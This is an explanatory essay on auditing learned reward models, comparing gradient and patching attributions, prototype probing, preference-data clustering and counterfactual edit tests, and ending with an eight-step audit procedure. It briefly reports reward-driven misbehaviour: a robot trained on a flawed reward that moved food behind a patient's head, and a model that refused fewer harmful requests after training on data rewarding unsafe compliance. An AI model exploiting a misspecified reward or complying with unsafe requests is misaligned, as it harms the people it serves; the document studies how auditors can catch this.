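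An auditor can collect the missing data by training an agent on the reward and recording its movements. The auditor can then add these to the dataset and cluster again, so that some centroids lie where the agent goes.

### What reward-lens measured

Reward models for language models are much larger, and some work on them concerns internal components, not input features. The paper *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying these components and applies it to two open 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork and ArmoRM. It uses about 695 preference pairs per model, covering helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

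The library compares two measures, linear attribution and activation patching. The reward is w·h + b, where h is the last layer's activations. Each of the model's 32 layers adds two outputs to h, one from an attention component and one from a feed-forward network. Linear attribution therefore splits the reward exactly into the dot product of w with each component's output, plus the contributions of the input embedding and the constant b. Activation patching swaps a component's activations between the preferred and the rejected answer, reruns the model and records how much the reward changes.

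If linear attribution identified the components that matter, the two measures would rank the 64 components similarly. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only three pairs, one in each of three categories, rather than from 695. Patching every component takes about 30 minutes per pair, and Nadaf did it only for those three.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
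|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

These six examples show that linear attribution can fail badly as a guide to the effect of a swap. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward network had the largest contribution, 5.60, but swapping late feed-forward networks had almost no effect. Swapping the first feed-forward network changed the reward by 30.31. Six examples are too few to establish that the relationship between attribution and swap effect is generally negative.

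Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, since other components can compensate for a late one. This can't explain the result for the last feed-forward network, because no component comes after it. A simpler explanation would be that this network adds nearly the same amount to both answers' rewards, so swapping it changes little.

These results don't test input gradients, which include every path from the input to the reward. Linear attribution counts only what a component adds directly to h and leaves out how later layers use its output. The lesson, as with complete attributions, is that an exact breakdown of a score may not predict what happens when one part changes.

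Nadaf also added concept directions to the model's activations in varying amounts. Skywork's reward rose almost linearly for all six concepts, so these slopes held over a range and not just at a point. However, "confidence" and "hedging" both raised the reward, with slopes of 0.77 and 0.71. Since the two concepts are nearly opposites, their vectors may share something unrelated to either name, such as the style of the example texts.

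### Checking a slope before making the swap

Gradients can estimate the effect of a swap without rerunning the model for every component. If g is the reward's gradient with respect to a component's activations and d is the change that the swap makes, the estimate is g·d. This is attribution patching, and unlike linear attribution it accounts for later layers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study when it fails. Their reliability score compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate:

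R = |dᵀHd| / (2|g·d|),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If R is close to 0, the estimate is probably accurate. If R is near 1 or above, the error may be as large as the estimate. The calculation needs only one extra backward pass.

The same formula works for a step away from a centroid. In the running example f = x1·x2, a step of 0.1 in both features from the centroid of A gives R = 0.03, and a step of 1 in both gives R = 0.33. In both cases, R equals the error as a share of the estimate.

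A high R is more useful as a warning that the slope is unreliable than as a way to correct the prediction. For the saturating score 1 − exp(−5x), the step from x = 1 back to x = 0 has R = 2.5. The warning is correct, but adding the second-order term still leaves the predicted drop far too small. Zhang and Wang split large changes into smaller steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in an 8-billion-parameter language model. They tested language models with up to 9 billion parameters, but not reward models.

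Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component, not from the component's own curvature. The component's curvature and the later layers' curvature had a correlation of only 0.04, so an auditor can't judge a slope's reliability by looking at the component alone.

### Prototypes of preferences

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret a reward model's scores using centroids but not gradients. They record the last-layer activations from which the model computes its reward, for answers that people have labelled for six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness. For each quality, they use k-means to divide the answers into clusters according to the labels, and treat the centroids as prototypes. When a new answer's activations are close to a prototype for harmlessness, they conclude that its reward relies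 on harmlessness.

Distance alone doesn't support this conclusion, because an answer can be close to the "harmful" prototype even if the reward hardly changes between harmful and harmless answers. The slope along the line between the two prototypes would show whether it changes. But the reward is linear at this layer, so that slope equals the difference between the two clusters' average rewards, which an auditor can calculate without a gradient. To find out which features of the text cause the difference, the auditor would need gradients from an earlier layer.

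Distance works better as a measure of confidence. Huo and colleagues used a reward model to fine-tune a language model, and skipped any answer that was too far from every prototype. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the original model's 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% with no skipping and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of answers at random. A gradient doesn't show whether a new input is too far from the centroid for the cluster's explanation to apply, so distance from the centroid would be a sensible test of that.

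### Clusters in the preference data

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examine the preference data before anyone trains on it. Their main method uses features from a sparse autoencoder:

1. Cluster features that tend to be active together, so that each cluster represents a concept.
2. Group the preference pairs by the concepts in their answers, ignoring which answer was preferred.
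3. Within each group, measure how much more often a concept appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Subtract the same figure for the rest of the data.
4. Keep only the results that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on the preferences and compared its answers before and after training. The method's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed. A second version, which groups examples by their prompts, accounted for 58%, partly because many of its groups contain only about 0.1% of the data. The first version also showed that the dataset rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training.

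This is much stronger evidence about future behaviour than any reward gradient in the studies above, although the test used prompts from the training dataset. But the method, like activation patterns, measures associations. If preferred answers contain more tables and also more correct facts, it detects both, while a reward model trained on the data might respond to only one. That reward model's gradients at each group's centroid could show which one, provided the features vary separately enough for the model to distinguish them.

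When Bhalla and colleagues discouraged one kind of formatting during training, such as bold text, other kinds, such as tables and emoji, usually became rarer too. A preference labeled "bold text" may therefore be a more general preference for heavy formatting.

### Explanations that the reward model can reject

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use a reward model's scores to test explanations of those scores. They train a language model to compare two answers and propose reasons why one scored higher, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". A second language model then edits both answers, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. He, Wu and colleagues use both passing and failing reasons to train the first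 model further.

They tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three reasons per pair. For the reward model FsfairX, the best version had these success rates:

| Source of the reasons | Adding raises reward | Removing lowers reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardExplainer | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Fixed list of qualities | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |

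More than half of the best explainer's reasons still failed at least one test. Any change in the right direction, however small, counts as a pass, and there was no control group of random edits to compare the success rates with. Editing can also change more than the named behaviour. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled answer raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit made the answer more correct as well as more direct.

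He and colleagues also clustered the reasons from 100 pairs and condensed them into 15 general preferences for another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The list includes preferences both for direct answers without digressions and for broader background and implications. Each may be right for different prompts, but the list doesn't show which prompts. Averaging the gradients of clusters A and B has the same weakness. Clustering the prompts first and comparing slopes across clusters could separate the two preferences.

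The explanations had some practical value. He and colleagues wrote new training examples to counter the biases they found, which raised FsfairX's score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks from 70.2 to 77.8. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8, so about 60% of the gain didn't depend on the explanations.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) computes gradients with respect to text, but for training rather than auditing. It uses a language model to judge answers, takes the gradient of the judge's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding, and multiplies it by that embedding to get the token's reward. This is gradient times input, so the token rewards lack completeness, but an auditor could still use them to choose which words to edit first.

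### An audit that others can repeat

The studies above suggest the following sequence of steps for auditing a learned reward. None of these studies tested the central step, which is taking the reward's gradient at a cluster centroid.

| Step | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| 1. State what the reward should depend on. For a reward trained on preferences, compare answers to the same prompt, because the prompt's own offset is arbitrary. | Michaud and colleagues had the true rule. Nadaf, and He and colleagues, compared answers to the same prompt. |
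| 2. Cluster the training data together with the behaviour of an agent trained on the reward. | Huo and colleagues, and Bhalla and colleagues, clustered preference data. Nobody added the agent's behaviour and clustered again. |
| 3. Take signed gradients at each centroid and at several real members. | Untested at centroids. Michaud and colleagues, and Tien and colleagues, used gradients at individual inputs. |
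| 4. Compute R for the changes of interest. | Tested by Zhang and Wang on language models, but not on reward models. |
| 5. Turn the gradients into a rule that predicts the reward for inputs not in the data. | Tested in the gridworld only. |
| 6. Make those inputs and compare the rewards with the predictions. | Tested with hand-made images in the gridworld, and with edited text by He and colleagues, who predicted only the direction of change. |
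| 7. Change the environment in a way that should break the suspected rule. | Tested in the gridworld and on Atari games. |
| 8. Train an agent on the reward and judge it by an independent standard. | Tested by Michaud and colleagues in games and by Tien and colleagues with robots. Huo and colleagues did this for a language model, but not to check a gradient explanation. |

Step 8 takes the most computation, but an auditor who skips it can misjudge a reward. In the gridworld, an auditor who stopped at step 7 would have rejected a reward that trained good agents in both environments. Stopping after measuring accuracy on new preferences would have been worse, because the auditor would have approved the reward that trained a robot to move food behind a patient's head.
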